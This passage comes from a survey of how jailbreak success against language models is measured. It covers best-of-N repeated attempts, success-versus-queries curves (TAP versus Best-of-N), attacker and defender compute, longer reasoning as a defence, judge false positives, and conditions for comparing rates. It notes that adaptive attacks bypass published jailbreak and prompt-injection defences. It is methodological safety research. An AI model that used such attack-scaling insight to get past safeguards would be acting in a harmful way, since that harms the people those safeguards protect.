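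The slow tail makes it hard to predict success after many attempts from a test with few attempts. Estimating p for each request and applying the formula can miss requests that rarely succeed. For example, a request that succeeds 0.5% of the time has a 61% chance of producing no success in 100 attempts. When that happens, the method treats the request as unbreakable, although at least one of 1,000 attempts would almost certainly succeed.

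*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) instead fits a curve to how the probability of a successful attack varies across requests. Between n and N attempts, the share of requests still unbroken is multiplied by (n/N)^α, with α taken from the fit. For example, if 40% of requests are unbroken after 100 attempts and α is 0.4, about 0.4 × 0.1^0.4 = 16% are unbroken after 1,000. The paper tests this method on 159 harmful requests with 12 combinations of attack, model and judge. Predictions for 1,000 attempts, made from 100, were off by 1.66 percentage points on average, compared with 12.04 for the naive method. Each fitted α applies only to the attack, model, judge and set of requests used to fit it.

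Attempts may also depend on each other. Suppose 1% of an attacker's wordings work, and the model always gives the same reply to the same wording. An attacker who sends one randomly chosen wording 100 times then has a 1% chance of succeeding at least once. The chance is 9.6% with ten independently chosen wordings sent ten times each, and 63% with 100 independently chosen wordings sent once each. An attacker who learns from each failure may do better still. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) concludes that near-duplicates, independent samples and adaptive attempts produce different curves, so an evaluator has to describe how the attack generates its attempts as well as how many it makes. Varying the attack can also break more requests. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) found that the best single version of an attack missed requests that other versions broke.

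### Success plotted against queries

Instead of choosing a single number of attempts, k, an evaluator can plot the attack success rate against k, which gives an upside-down security evaluation curve. He, Wen and colleagues (2026) did this in *Fair ASR* for 11 attacks on five models, using 200 harmful requests and at most 100 queries to the target model per request.

Which attack succeeded on more requests depended on the number of queries allowed. Against Llama 3.1 8B, the TAP attack had succeeded on 121 requests after five queries, and the Best-of-N attack on 87. After 100 queries, Best-of-N had succeeded on 192 and TAP on 183. TAP's early lead is far too large to be chance. The later gap of nine requests could be chance, so we can be more confident that TAP lost its lead than that Best-of-N is better at 100 queries.

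He and colleagues prefer queries to computing power as the unit of attack strength because outsiders can count queries to any model but can't measure the computation inside a commercial one. Queries are also scarce, since providers limit them and may suspend accounts that send harmful requests. But a count of queries to the target leaves out the attacker's other work. The attack that needed the fewest queries to the target, 3.9 on average, made many calls to the attacker's own model to prepare them. Among the attacks that used such a helper model, none needed the fewest calls to both models at every success level.

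### Computing power on both sides

*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2024) measured attack strength in computing power. It mostly tested classifiers built from language models, on tasks such as recognising spam, where the right answer is known, so no judge is needed. The models came from two families and ranged from 7.6 million to 14 billion parameters. An attack counted as successful only if the model had classified the unaltered input correctly.

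Spending more computing power on the attacks made them steadily more successful against models of every size, and larger models were not reliably harder to fool. On film reviews, the main attack almost always succeeded against the smallest model in one family and succeeded less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam, however, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to fool than one with 124 million.

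Adversarial training helped more. On the spam task, an attack that used 0.0001% as much compute as the model's original training succeeded about 50% of the time. After adversarial training that used 0.001% as much compute as the original training, the attack succeeded less than 10% of the time.

The researchers then plotted the computing power an attacker needs for a 2% success rate against the computing power the defender uses for adversarial training, with both axes logarithmic. The slope was below 1 for every model size. With a slope of 0.5, for instance, when the defender doubles its computing power, the attacker needs only 2^0.5 ≈ 1.41 times as much as before. The curves of larger models lie higher, and Howe and colleagues suggest, by extrapolation, that defence could gain the advantage if models keep growing. However, the slopes were even less favourable to the defender when the attack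 differed from the one used in training.

Each model has one true security evaluation curve when attacks are limited by perturbation distance. If they are limited by computing power instead, the measured curve depends on the attack as well as the model, because a better algorithm achieves more with the same computing power. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports that stronger adaptive attacks bypass published defences against jailbreaks and against prompt injections, which are instructions planted in material that a model reads.

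Defenders can also use extra computing power while the model is running. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025), a study from OpenAI, tested o1-preview and o1-mini, two early models that reason at length before answering. It varied the amount of reasoning and the attacker's effort together. Depending on the attack, effort meant the length of the planted text or the number of queries, optimisation steps or planted instructions.

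On tasks with a clear right answer, such as arithmetic with misleading text inserted, the attack success rate at a given level of attacker effort usually fell towards zero as the model reasoned longer. It sometimes rose first, apparently because a model needs some reasoning to follow the attacker's instructions.

Forty people also attacked o1-preview at five levels of reasoning, without knowing which level they faced. They looked for 20 successful prompts at each level, and the researchers then tried each prompt at the other four levels. The third column below is one divided by the second. It gives the probability that an attempt succeeds, if attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed.

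| Reasoning level | Attempts per success | Implied success per attempt | Success of prompts found at other levels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 11.0 | 9.1% | 36% |
| 2 | 16.8 | 6.0% | 30% |
| 3 | 15.6 | 6.4% | 21% |
| 4 | 15.9 | 6.3% | 20% |
| 5 | 22.6 | 4.4% | 19% |

More reasoning halves the success rate per attempt between the lowest and highest levels. But by the formula, at least one of 100 attempts would succeed about 99% of the time even at level 5. With 20 successes per level, each average has a margin of error of roughly ±40%, so the three middle levels are indistinguishable.

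The last column is a transfer rate, measured on 80 prompts that had already succeeded at other reasoning levels. The prompts tried at level 1 had all succeeded at higher levels, and those tried at level 5 had all succeeded at lower ones. Part of the fall from 36% to 19% may therefore come from this difference in prompts rather than from an increase in the model's resistance.

*Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (Wu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) found that more reasoning also made smaller open models more robust, but made models less robust when the intermediate reasoning steps were accessible. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) found that extra reasoning improves robustness more in models that are already robust.

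More reasoning did not clearly help o1-preview and o1-mini resist reworded harmful requests. The attacker succeeded within a few attempts at every level of reasoning. Zaremba and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch between the grading program and the rules the models had learned. Many rewordings removed the harmful intent, so the model could answer within its rules while the grader still recorded a successful attack.

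### Judges that make mistakes

The choice of judge can change a success rate more than the choice of attack. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) tested eight attacks on three small models with 50 requests each. One attack had a success rate of 96.0% (144 of 150 cases) under a judge that only looks for standard refusal phrases, 62.7% under a trained classifier, and 2.7% (four cases) under a language model that also scored how specific and convincing each reply was. The researchers read 50 of the replies and found that 31 merely restated the request.

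No judge was consistently the strictest. The classifier found no successes at all for another attack, to which the language model gave 37.3%.

A judge has its own detection rate and false positive rate. If a is the true success rate for single attempts, then

reported rate = detection rate × a + false positive rate × (1 − a)

Chouldechova and colleagues describe two equally vulnerable systems, with a = 0.5, and a judge that is right 80% of the time on both. The reported rates are nevertheless 0.46 and 0.60. Those figures imply a detection rate of 0.76 and a false positive rate of 0.16 on the first system, and 0.90 and 0.30 on the second. The judge's overall accuracy isn't enough to correct the reported rates, but an evaluator who knows the detection and false positive rates for each system can reverse the formula. For the first system, this gives (0.46 − 0.16) / (0.76 − 0.16) = 0.5.

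Repeated attempts make a false positive more likely on each request. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless replies, independently each time, it will report a success on 39.5% of requests after 50 attempts even if the model never gives a harmful reply. Nguyen and colleagues also sent 50 unaltered requests to Llama 2 7B 100 times each. The phrase-matching judge reported at least one success on every request, the classifier on 80% and the language-model judge on 50%. One of the researchers estimated about 42% from an informal reading. In the main test, with one attempt per request, all three judges had reported 0% for this model.

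The largest comparison of judge models with human labellers is *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), which collected 6,642 human labels for replies from four models under several attacks. On a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies, four judge models did little better than chance. The result is less general than the title suggests, because people labelled only replies that a fifth judge had already flagged as harmful, so the data included few plain refusals, which are easy to recognise.

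Reported success rates, however, depend on the flagged replies. People considered 1,437 of the 6,642 flagged replies (22%) harmful. (The paper attaches its percentages to the wrong groups.) In one comparison, the attack with the highest reported success rate had the lowest after the researchers multiplied each rate by the share of flagged replies that were harmful. This correction removes false successes but can't restore real ones that the fifth judge missed. Asking several judges did not solve the problem either, since on some kinds of request they agreed almost unanimously and were wrong.

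### When two success rates are comparable

Chouldechova and colleagues set two conditions for a meaningful comparison. Conceptual coherence requires that the underlying quantities be worth comparing, which rules out comparing the best of 392 attempts with a single attempt. Measurement validity requires that each reported rate be a sound estimate of its quantity. A significance test cannot fix a failure of either condition because it accounts only for chance variation.

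To meet the first condition, an evaluator needs a threat model, as with classifiers. For language models, the threat model must also define what counts as a success and which population of requests the test represents.

The second condition can fail before anyone attacks the model. One collection of 160 "harmful" requests includes a question about how paid subscriptions to adult websites work. Models answered 80% to 94% of the requests in some categories without any attack. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that the provider's policy clearly prohibited answering one of the ten requests in the political category and clearly permitted answering two. The other seven were borderline. Counting answers to permitted questions as failures is the same mistake as counting a classifier's answer as wrong after an attack has changed what the image shows.

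The two conditions apply to comparisons of rates. A single reply that people have confirmed as harmful proves that a model can produce it, however many attempts it took.
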